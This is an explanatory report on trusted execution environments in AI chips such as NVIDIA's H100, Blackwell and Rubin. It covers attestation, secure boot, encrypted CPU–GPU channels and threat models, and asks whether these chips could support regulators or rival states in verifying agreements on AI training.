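# Trusted execution environments on AI chips: are existing chips ready for secure verification, or are new ones needed?

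## What is a trusted execution environment, and what would verification ask of it?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the operator (whoever holds the machine and administers its software) should be unable to read or alter its contents. The hardware can also issue signed evidence of which software started there. Cloud providers rent machines with TEEs to customers who don't want the provider's staff to see their sensitive data, such as medical records. The industry calls this confidential computing.

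Some of the chips that train and run large AI models now have TEEs too, and AI governance researchers have proposed using them for verification. If a chip can prove to an outsider what software it started, a regulator, or even a rival government, might be able to check how the chip is used without seeing the models and data on it. It is not yet clear whether the chips already in data centres are secure enough for this, whether added hardware could make them so, or whether new chips are needed, and the answer depends largely on who the attacker is.

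### How an ordinary server starts

An AI server contains central processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs). The CPUs run the operating system and most other software. The GPUs do most of the computation involved in training or running a model, applying the same few arithmetic operations to many numbers at once. A CPU keeps most of its working data in separate memory chips, which it reads and writes over a set of wires called a bus.

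The software starts in layers. At power-on, the CPU runs a small program stored in read-only memory, which loads the firmware. The firmware sets up memory and attached devices, then loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Cloud servers add a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and different customers can rent virtual machines on the same physical computer.

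These lower layers, the host software, belong to the operator. The hypervisor manages every virtual machine's memory, so it can read that memory. Encrypting data on disk or on the network does not prevent this, because a program has to decrypt its data before it can work on them.

### What a TEE adds

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an association of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, defines a TEE in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as an environment that provides assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, change that data, or change the code. Unauthorised parties may include the hypervisor, the system administrators and the owner of the hardware. For verification, the assurance about code matters at least as much as secrecy, because it gives an outsider grounds to believe the machine's results.

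A TEE protects a workload's data largely by encrypting its memory. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor reads encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload, works on it inside the TEE, and encrypts it again before it leaves. No software on the machine can read the key. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it can read the workload's memory only as ciphertext. It can also observe which parts of memory the workload uses and when, which reveals more about the workload than one might expect.

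Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program, which its developers usually had to restructure. Newer ones, mainly AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine, which runs existing software unmodified. This design requires more code to be free of serious flaws, because the protected area now includes the virtual machine's operating system.

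Isolation alone is of little use to someone in another city, who cannot tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one. Two start-up mechanisms deal with this, and they are easy to confuse. Secure boot makes the chip refuse any firmware that lacks a signature from an approved party, normally the hardware vendor. Measurement refuses nothing and keeps a record. Before each layer starts, the layer beneath it computes a hash of the new code, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the code changes. In a common scheme the chip folds each hash into a register *R* by the rule

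*R*(new) = H( *R*(old) ‖ H(code) )

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, so a malicious bootloader has no means of deleting the entry for itself.

The chain of measurements has to start with a part of the chip that nothing else measures. This part, the root of trust, has a secret key built in. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the device's key, and the device's key certifies the key that signs reports. Anyone can trace these certificates back to the manufacturer's public certificate. Without them, a valid signature on a measurement proves only that some key signed it. A report that contains the measurements and a signature backed by these certificates is called an attestation.

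### A small example: releasing the key to a model

Suppose a company owns a valuable AI model and wants to run it on a rented server. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, describes a similar case, in which a manufacturer releases a model's key only to a device that has passed a check. On a cloud server, the process could work as follows.

1. The company reviews the program that will run the model, packs it into a virtual-machine image and works out what measurement the image should produce. It copies the model to the server in encrypted form and keeps the key at home.
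2. The cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine from the image, and the processor measures it.
3. The virtual machine contacts the company's checking service, which replies with a nonce, a random number that it will never use again.
4. The virtual machine generates a fresh pair of encryption keys, one public and one private, and passes the public key and the nonce to the processor. The processor puts both into a report, together with the measurement, its own model and firmware version, and its security settings, and signs the report.
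5. The checking service follows the certificate chain to the manufacturer, confirms that nobody has revoked the keys, and compares the nonce, the measurement, the firmware version and the settings with what it expects.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the public key from the report and sends it over. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

If a provider tampers with the image, the measurement changes and the provider gets no key. If it replays an old report, the nonce does not match. If it passes along a genuine report and listens in, it cannot decrypt the message it intercepts. Imitating the TEE in software also fails unless a certified signing key has leaked, because the provider would need one to sign the report.

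An attestation report has limits even when every check passes. It describes the software at launch, but ANSSI points out that a confidential virtual machine can later add memory pages that no measurement covers. The usual remedy is to have the first code check whatever it loads next, which then does the same for what it loads, and so on. A hash also doesn't show what a program does, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the program with that hash. Finally, the report covers only one environment, and the same server may be running others.

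### What a verifier of AI rules wants to know

In the literature on AI agreements the prover is the party whose AI activity is under check, and the verifier is the party that checks it. (Engineers also use "verifier" for the program that examines an attestation report, which is a much narrower job.) Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what such a verifier would have to establish. They limit themselves to large-scale activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. The prover begins by declaring, confidentially, which large clusters of chips it owns and what it ran on them, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data and training code. The verifier then has four subgoals:

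- 1.A: the declared work really happened as declared, so that the declared models and outputs came from the declared process;
- 1.B: the declared work complied with the rules;
- 2.A: the declared clusters did no large-scale work beyond what the prover declared;
- 2.B: the prover has no undeclared large clusters.

If all four subgoals are met, the prover cannot have broken the rules at large scale. A prover who wants to cheat will target the subgoal that is easiest to get around, so verification is about as strong as the weakest of the four.

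*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a company that declares that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs only runs a particular set of models. Under subgoal 1.A, the verifier checks whether those models produced the logged outputs. Under 1.B, it checks whether the models were permitted and whether, for example, the required safety filters were on. Under 2.A, it checks whether some of the 10,000 GPUs were used for undeclared training, and under 2.B, whether there is another, undeclared data centre.

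TEEs help with some of these subgoals more than others. They suit 1.A well because an attestation is signed evidence of what a machine loaded, and software that the verifier has approved could then log what the machine did. For 1.B, they can keep both parties' secrets. The two parties inspect a testing program in advance, then the prover supplies its model and the verifier its test questions, both encrypted. The program runs inside a TEE, where neither party can see the other's contribution. Baker and colleagues note that the program's output can be as small as "pass" or "fail", which leaves very little room to smuggle out the model's weights. Subgoal 2.A is harder because a true report about one workload does not rule out a second one. For 2.B, an undeclared chip sends no reports, so the verifier must rely largely on other methods, such as inspections to confirm that chips have not moved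 to undeclared sites.

### Who holds the machine, who made it, and what an attacker can afford

Whether a TEE is good enough for verification depends on which of three settings it is used in. These settings differ more than you would expect from the terms they share.

In the cloud, the customer distrusts the provider that holds the machines, but both usually trust the company that made the chips, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The likely attackers are a rogue administrator, an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, or another customer on the same server. They may be very capable with software, but few of them can take a server apart unnoticed, and a provider caught attacking its own customers would stand to lose far more than most customers' data are worth.

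In the audit setting, a regulator or outside evaluator checks an AI company. The company, or a cloud provider working for it, holds the machines, and the same vendors made them. Here the operator may gain from a false report. A large AI company can take its time opening its own servers, hire hardware specialists and buy laboratory equipment. But it is subject to courts and searches, its employees may reveal cheating, and it has no authority to make a chip vendor hand over signing keys.

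In the treaty setting, rival states check each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. The question has some practical urgency because the two governments agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They were still far apart in November, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

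Here the prover's own state, or a company under its authority, holds and guards the machines. The chip maker is also a problem, because it is probably based in one of the two countries. American inspectors might accept the built-in keys of American chips in a Chinese data centre, but Chinese inspectors looking at the same kind of chip in Texas would have to wonder whether Washington had pressured the vendor. With Chinese-made chips, the worry is reversed. Gloria Z writes that such an adversary may have physical access to data centres in advance, leverage over hardware vendors and an enormous capacity for intelligence operations.

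The designers of commercial TEEs did not set out to stop an adversary like that. The Confidential Computing Consortium says the aim is to make attacks by the operator no longer "economically or logically viable", and adds that nation states, among others, may weigh the costs differently. It says a TEE should address simple physical attacks, such as monitoring the bus, but leaves out invasive attacks on the chip and tampering during manufacture. Hardware vendors promise less. According to ANSSI, their security targets exclude all physical attacks, as well as attacks by the manufacturer or its supply chain, including state-level ones. Even for cloud use, ANSSI advises customers who think their provider may be actively hostile not to rely on confidential computing.

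A cloud customer mostly worries that somebody will read the data, whereas a treaty verifier mostly worries about a forged report. Gloria Z explains that anyone who extracts the signing key from a single chip can in principle produce valid attestations for any software, even without the chip at hand. Under a treaty, the government that owns the machine may also control the software and benefit from the forgery, and it may have years to extract the key. The verifier also asks about everything the chips did, not just about one job as a cloud customer would.

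Baker and colleagues expect current implementations to be hackable, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not hold up against well-resourced states. Neither group concludes that TEEs are useless for treaties. States can negotiate the right to visit, which cloud customers never get, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues accordingly would accept a secure boot that can be broken, provided that breaking it leaves traces that random inspections would find. Inspectors would then need a way to tell a sound chip from one that has been tampered with, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem.

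## How does confidential computing work on an AI chip?

The best-documented case is NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA says was the first to support confidential computing. NVIDIA published an overview, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), when the feature entered early access. It explains the design goals and the attestation procedure but gives little detail about what each part of the chip does.

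In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out by experiment much of the design that NVIDIA has not documented. They attached one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed-source ones, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Because the GPU's firmware is closed, they could observe the system only from the CPU's side and had to infer the rest.

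### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

A workload on a GPU relies on a program on the CPU to load the model, prepare the input, send the GPU commands and collect the results. The program does this through a driver, the part of the operating system that controls the GPU. If the hypervisor could read the program's memory, it would get the weights and the prompts before they reached the GPU.

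NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, such as one provided by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Intel (2026) tells users of its attestation service that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 TEE designs for GPUs and other accelerators and found that 42 also rely on a TEE in the CPU. The confidential virtual machine has full control over the GPU, and Gu and colleagues note that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has in effect compromised the GPU's protection as well.

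The CPU blocks all devices, including the GPU, from the virtual machine's private memory because the host controls those devices. The GPU therefore can't fetch its data directly. The CPU and GPU are connected by a standard link called PCIe, which is exposed to the host and to anyone who attaches a probe. To solve this, NVIDIA uses an encrypted channel between the GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine.

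### The parts of the GPU that matter

Five parts of the H100 do most of the security work. The table follows Gu and colleagues' reconstruction.

| Part | What it does | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor | Public documentation and driver code |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver | Driver code |
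| SEC2, a security processor | Decrypts and checks incoming data and commands; wipes freed memory | Driver code and patents |
| | Sets up the protected memory and signs attestation reports | Inference from patents; other sources disagree |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of protected memory, decrypting and encrypting on the way | NVIDIA's documentation and driver code |
| Compute protected region | Holds the workload's code and data, out of the host's reach | NVIDIA's documentation |

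The compute protected region takes up most of the GPU's memory, and everything in it is in plaintext. This lets the GPU calculate at full speed, but only access rules and packaging protect the data there. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU, and Nertney considers them safe from common physical tools such as interposers, which an attacker inserts between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. The threat model does not cover an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside.

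Access rules stop the workload from leaking data. Once one of the GPU's compute engines accesses the protected region, the hardware blocks that engine from all other memory. Only the copy engines and a few security processors can move data across the region's boundary. One of these processors, SEC2, can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signals it sends back to the driver are unprotected. Gu and colleagues found no explanation for this limitation.

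### From power-on to a trusted state

The operator's hypervisor decides whether the GPU runs in confidential mode. The choice takes effect at the next reset, when the firmware wipes the GPU's memory and registers and then turns on a firewall. A developer mode relaxes the protections so that programmers can measure their code's performance. A verifier should check which mode is on in the attestation report rather than take the operator's word for it.

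The GPU then starts in stages, each of which checks the next. According to a reply in a thread about the H100's root of trust on NVIDIA's developer forum, which Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer, the order is an external security chip (on boards that have one), the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. The external chip checks the FSP's firmware, and the FSP's own read-only start-up code checks that firmware again.

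According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads. The driver sends it the memory address of a small loader program, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the loader, which verifies and starts the GSP's main firmware. Gu and colleagues add that these files begin in ordinary, unprotected memory. The FSP copies the loader before checking it, so altering the original afterwards doesn't help the host.

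How SEC2 starts is less clear, because that step happens entirely inside the chip. The sources also conflict on which processor switches the GPU into confidential mode. It is the FSP according to an NVIDIA conference talk, but SEC2 according to the company's patents. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the function from one to the other, and argue that this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for a cloud customer, but which circuit does what would matter much more to an inspector who hopes to compare a physical chip with its published design.

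### The handshake and the 44 keys

Once the GSP is running, the driver and the GSP agree on a secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard by which devices identify themselves and set up encrypted sessions. The core of it is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In the simplest version, the driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a*, and the GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g*^*b*, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Both can now compute

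*K* = (*g*^*b*)^*a* = (*g*^*a*)^*b*

but an eavesdropper who has seen both messages has no practical way to find *K*. The driver also has to authenticate the GPU, because a hypervisor sitting between them could otherwise carry out a separate exchange with each side.

The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from this master secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 on the H100:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number |
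|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Traffic from user programs (2), from the drivers (2) and for wiping memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels | 32 |

NVIDIA encrypts the traffic with AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering:

(*C*, *T*) = AES-GCM( *K*, *IV*, *M* )

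Here *M* is the message, *C* is the ciphertext and *T* is an authentication tag, which won't match if anyone has changed *C*. The initialisation vector *IV* is a counter that increases with every message. Nertney explains that the receiver keeps its own count instead of accepting the sender's. If the host records a valid message and sends it again later, the counts won't match and decryption fails.

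The keys last only as long as the session. The GPU cannot start a new session until a reset has wiped its memory, so an operator cannot detach it mid-job, connect it to another virtual machine and read the first machine's data.

### The firewall and the staging buffer

Normally, the host can read and change the GPU's control registers through a 16-megabyte window in its address space. Confidential mode blocks access to most of this window. Gu and colleagues read the whole window in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, first with the mode off and then with it on. With the mode off, roughly 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a non-zero value. With it on, 1,042 did, and 99.78% of reads returned zero.

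NVIDIA says the host needs some registers to manage the GPU, which is plausible, but no public list describes what the remaining 1,042 contain. Gu and colleagues have asked the company to explain them. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and a hardware debugging port, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health.

The same firewall blocks the host from the protected region, so data must pass through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read. To send a model's weights to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts them in private memory and writes the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its authentication tag and decrypts the weights into the protected region. Results follow the same path in reverse.

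Commands need protection too, since a host that could insert its own could change what the GPU computes. Gu and colleagues traced how commands are protected in the driver that moves data between CPU and GPU memory. The driver first sends SEC2 fixed commands, which are readable but carry authentication tags. SEC2 checks them and sets up 16 launch channels, whose queues are inside the protected region. From then on, the driver encrypts the commands it sends. Each channel alternates between a fixed step, which decrypts the next instruction, and a variable step, which carries it out. Gu and colleagues also found that some queue pointers and completion signals remain exposed in the staging buffer.

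They could not trace CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, in the same way. AI software mostly uses the GPU through CUDA, so the weights and prompts travel by this path. They intercepted calls to an encryption library and saw CUDA request the user-level keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They call the rest of their account of CUDA "reasoned speculation". NVIDIA states that the driver encrypts and signs all command buffers and GPU programs before they cross the PCIe link. So for the data that matter most to a verifier, the evidence is mainly NVIDIA's own description, plus signs that the expected keys are in use.

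### What the GPU's attestation report contains

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses on each H100. Nertney writes that the company then destroys every copy of it outside the chip. At each full reset, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to derive an attestation key, which stays the same unless that firmware changes. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

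A verifier checks the report in two stages, beginning with a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA's root certificate comes first, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioning authority, the individual device and the attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver supplies the rest. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate and a chain to match, so NVIDIA's checking software replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. The software also queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

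The report includes the verifier's nonce, the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the board), and 64 measurement records. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier uses the version numbers to fetch NVIDIA's matching reference files, which list the allowed values for each record. It checks the signatures on these files, then compares each record with its allowed values. If any record does not match, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the user can set the GPU to "ready" and start work.

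Public sources disagree about which processor produces the signature. Gu and colleagues infer from the patents that SEC2 does, and that only SEC2 can read the identity key. According to the reply on NVIDIA's forum, the signing happens in an isolated section of the GSP's firmware.

### Two reports with different jobs

The GPU's measurements don't cover the workload. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's current list of the claims in a checked report, covers the certificates, the nonce, the firmware versions, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. It has no entry for the model, the prompt or the program that handles them. A GPU could therefore produce an equally good report whether it was running a permitted chatbot or a forbidden training job.

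The word "driver" in the list is misleading. A developer modified NVIDIA's kernel driver, found that the GPU's attestation still passed, and asked about it in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The answer was that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". This matters because the driver negotiates the session keys, and an altered driver could hand them to the host.

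The CPU's report has to fill this gap. It contains the measurement of the virtual machine, which can cover the operating system, the driver and the AI software. For that to work, whoever builds the image has to include them in what the CPU measures at launch, or arrange for code that was itself measured to check them afterwards.

| What the verifier wants to know | Where the evidence comes from |
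|---|---|
| Is the CPU genuine, with acceptable firmware? | CPU report |
| Which operating system, GPU driver and AI software started? | CPU report |
| Is the GPU genuine, with approved firmware and debugging off? | GPU report |
| Which weights, prompt and output were involved? | Neither report alone; software covered by the CPU report has to record them |

A verifier also needs to know that the GPU report comes from the GPU used by the virtual machine in the CPU report. NVIDIA's list doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so a genuine report could in principle come from a GPU that is doing something else. To prevent this, measured software inside the virtual machine can request the GPU's report over its own session and use the GPU only if the check succeeds. Trust in the GPU then depends on the CPU report, which verifies the software that checks the GPU. This is why *C8s* (2026),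 a design for confidential cloud clusters, calls the CPU the "trust anchor".

Intel's attestation service accepts CPU and GPU evidence in one request, for up to eight GPUs. It checks the CPU's part itself and by default forwards the GPUs' part to NVIDIA. Someone still has to decide in advance which results are acceptable. In Intel's sample result, for example, both GPUs shown pass every check, but the CPU's status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories attached.

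### A worked example: did this model answer this prompt?

Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that it runs a particular model on a cloud provider's servers. The regulator wants to confirm that this model answered a test prompt, and the company wants to keep the weights from both the regulator and the provider. The check could be built from existing parts by adding the GPU's report and a signed record of the answer to the earlier example of releasing a model's key to a rented server.

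1. The company and the regulator agree on an open-source inference server, the program that loads a model and answers prompts. They build a virtual-machine image with this program and the GPU driver in it, and each works out the expected measurement. The company encrypts the weights, keeps the key, and declares the hash of the unencrypted weights, *h*(model), to the regulator.
2. The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode, resets it and starts the virtual machine. The CPU measures the image. The driver and the GPU complete their handshake and derive the session keys.
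3. The company and the regulator each send a nonce. For each nonce, the inference server obtains a signed report from the GPU. It also creates one key pair for receiving secrets and another for signing results, and the CPU issues a report that covers the nonce and both public keys.
4. Both parties check the CPU report as in the earlier example, including the measurement of the image.
5. Both parties check the GPU report: the five certificates and their revocation status, the nonce, the 64 records against NVIDIA's reference values, and the debug setting.
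6. If both reports pass, the company encrypts the key to the weights with the server's public key and sends it.
7. The server decrypts the weights in private memory, computes their hash, and sends them to the GPU through the staging buffer.
8. The regulator sends the prompt over an encrypted connection, with a new nonce *n*. The server runs the model and returns the output with a signature

   *s* = Sign( *h*(model), *h*(instructions), *h*(prompt), *h*(output), *n* )

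   where the instructions are the standing text that the company places before every prompt.
9. The regulator verifies the signature with the public key from step 3 and compares *h*(model) with the hash that the company declared.

Steps 7 and 8 resemble published designs. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes the same arrangement for secret weights behind an open-source server. The server computes the hash and includes it in the attestation evidence, and the verifier trusts the hash because it can read the server's code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) divides the record into separate signed statements for the model, the input and the finished answer. It hashes the weights once, at start-up, which avoids reading a very large file for every prompt.

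Different checks catch different kinds of cheating. If the provider alters the inference server or the GPU driver, the CPU report reveals the change in step 4, but the GPU report would look normal. Step 5 detects outdated or modified GPU firmware. If the provider secretly loads a weaker or better-behaved model, both reports pass, and only the hash comparison in step 9 reveals the swap. That comparison depends entirely on the server's code. If the regulator had approved a program with a hidden option to forward prompts to another model, all nine steps could succeed even when that other model produced the answer.

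The hash also identifies only a file, so the regulator cannot use it to learn what the model can do or whether the company's customers get the same model. To show what the model can do, *Attestable Audit* proposes running a benchmark inside a TEE and issuing a certificate that ties the scores to the hash. To check that customers get the same model, the regulator would need signed records from the servers that handle their requests, and some way of knowing that it had all the records.

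## Which AI chips have it, and where is it in use?

Most of the AI chips with well-documented support for confidential computing come from NVIDIA. The company introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Its older Ampere chips, such as the A100, don't have it. NVIDIA says its newest generation, Rubin, is its third with confidential computing and that the protection covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

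A company may announce a feature long before customers can use it, so the table separates the stages.

| Chip | Where the TEE is | Announced | Shipped | Offered in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere | None | No | No | No |
| NVIDIA Hopper | GPU, plus an Intel or AMD CPU | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example on Microsoft Azure |
| NVIDIA Blackwell with an Intel or AMD CPU | GPU and CPU | Yes | Yes | Yes, for example in Apple's service on Google Cloud |
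| NVIDIA Blackwell with a Grace CPU | GPU only | By a server maker | Hardware yes, full TEE doubtful | No clear example |
| NVIDIA Rubin | GPU, CPU and the links between them | Yes | Yes | Unclear; cloud providers are "adopting" it |
| Google TPU | Disputed; possibly only the host | Yes | Disputed | In Google's own private AI service |
| AMD Instinct | Not confirmed on the GPU | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
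| AWS Trainium | Not confirmed on the chip; Amazon isolates the host | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Huawei Ascend | Chip | Research design | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Graphcore GC200 | Chip, with no need for a CPU TEE | Yes | Experimental | No |

### Claims that need correcting

Features can be announced before they are available, as happened with Blackwell. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine over encrypted links. In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary. NVIDIA now lists the B200, a Blackwell GPU, with multi-GPU support in *Supported Platforms*, which covers hardware it has validated for one of its confidential computing software packages.

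Sources conflict on whether the Blackwell racks that use NVIDIA's own Grace CPU can run confidential virtual machines. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, advertises them on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs. But Nertney and Mandakolathur say the CPU must be an Intel or AMD model with its own TEE. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, Grace doesn't support Arm's standard for confidential virtual machines because NVIDIA fixed the chip's design before Arm had finished the standard.

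However, in another thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether all Grace–Blackwell chips lacked support or only the small GB10, and the reply was that the problem "is specific to the GB10". This implies that the larger racks do have support, but the reply didn't explain how a rack could do without a TEE on the CPU. The Grace racks are also missing from NVIDIA's validated list. That is only weak evidence that they lack support, because the B300 is missing too, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives benchmark results for a B300 server with confidential mode on. On balance, a verifier should assume that Grace-based racks cannot provide a full TEE until NVIDIA documents a working configuration.

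Two other claims are too strong. In its announcement of Rubin, NVIDIA writes that attestation ensures the system is "tamper-proof", but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threat model for Hopper and Blackwell. NVIDIA also promises on its product page that companies can move "any model" into a TEE without changing code. Further down the page, it claims this only for "many supported workloads", and the 2025 release notes list dozens of programming functions that don't work in confidential mode.

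### Chips from other companies

Sources disagree about whether Google's TPUs, the chips on which Google trains and runs most of its own models, support confidential computing. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack overview by elsiejang1, says they do not yet, but Gloria Z notes that Google mentions TPU enclaves in the design of its private AI service. Both could be right if Google isolates the servers around the TPUs but the TPUs themselves have no TEE. In that case, an outside verifier would have to trust Google's servers to report truthfully what the TPUs did.

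AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves protect the host rather than the AI chip. SEV-SNP works on AMD's CPUs, often with an NVIDIA GPU attached, so it doesn't show that AMD's Instinct GPUs have a TEE. Nitro Enclaves isolate part of a server's CPU and memory, not its Trainium chips.

Researchers at Huawei published a design for a TEE on the company's Ascend chips in 2024, but it is unclear whether any Ascend product includes it. Graphcore, a British chip company, worked with Microsoft to put experimental TEE support into its GC200 chip, with a root of trust and encryption engines on the chip itself. Graphcore's design does not rely on a TEE in the CPU, so it is one of the few exceptions to the pattern Wang and colleagues found in their survey. It never became a widely available cloud service.

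### How much installed computing could switch it on?

Confidential mode stays off until the operator enables it. Hopper and Blackwell servers may first need newer firmware and a newer operating system. In the setup that NVIDIA's validated list covers, the operator also has to switch all the GPUs in a server to confidential mode at once. So the number of machines that could use the mode is probably much larger than the number that do.

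There are no good public figures for the share of the world's AI computing that could use a TEE. The share depends mainly on how much of that computing comes from other companies' chips and how much from NVIDIA's Grace-based racks. Suppose, for illustration, that NVIDIA's Hopper and newer chips supplied 60% of installed computing, and that half of this was in Grace-based racks. Then 30% of installed computing could run a full TEE, or 60% if the Grace-based racks turned out to support one too. Rubin should raise the share over time, since its CPUs are part of the protected system. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* lists OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Meta among the companies already receiving it.

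Even a high share would leave gaps, because AI companies use chips from several vendors. elsiejang1 points out that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and that OpenAI made deals with AMD and Broadcom in 2025. A verifier who could only check NVIDIA chips would miss part of what these companies do.

NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list the firmware versions needed for confidential mode on the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. This matters for treaties because it means that at least some of the NVIDIA chips in Chinese data centres could run in this mode.

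### What companies use it to prove

Large cloud providers, including Microsoft and Google, rent out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. The customer receives the CPU and GPU reports, which show that its own software started on genuine hardware. Nobody else learns anything, because the customer is paying for confidentiality.

To protect model weights on machines they don't control, AI companies release the decryption key only after attestation, which shows the model's owner that approved software will handle the weights. For example, Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect SpaceXAI's weights on Dell systems at customers' sites. NVIDIA offers a reference design for this kind of protection.

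Private AI services for consumers send the proof to the user's device. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone, using servers with its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the service to Google Cloud in 2026, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Before a device trusts a server, it checks that the server runs software Apple has approved. Apple also promises to publish all the binaries so that outside researchers can examine the software that devices trust.

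In addition to using confidential computing, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. These measures address swapped hardware and vendors that might cheat, which are problems a treaty verifier would also have. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

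Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp work similarly. The user's app checks an attestation and then opens an encrypted connection to the TEE. This is meant to show the user that the company cannot read the request, although an audit of Meta's design found gaps in what its measurements covered.

### Confidential evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot in 2024 that came closer to verification. The purpose was to let the institute test a model without seeing its weights or showing Anthropic its questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

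1. Each party put its confidential material on its own server, together with a made-up version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the evaluation code.
3. Both parties reviewed the code and the rules for its use, and signed their approval. They could also check the TEE, an H100 with an AMD CPU on Azure, through attestation services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft.
4. The servers sent the real model and questions to the TEE in encrypted form. It ran the code, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

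With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run.

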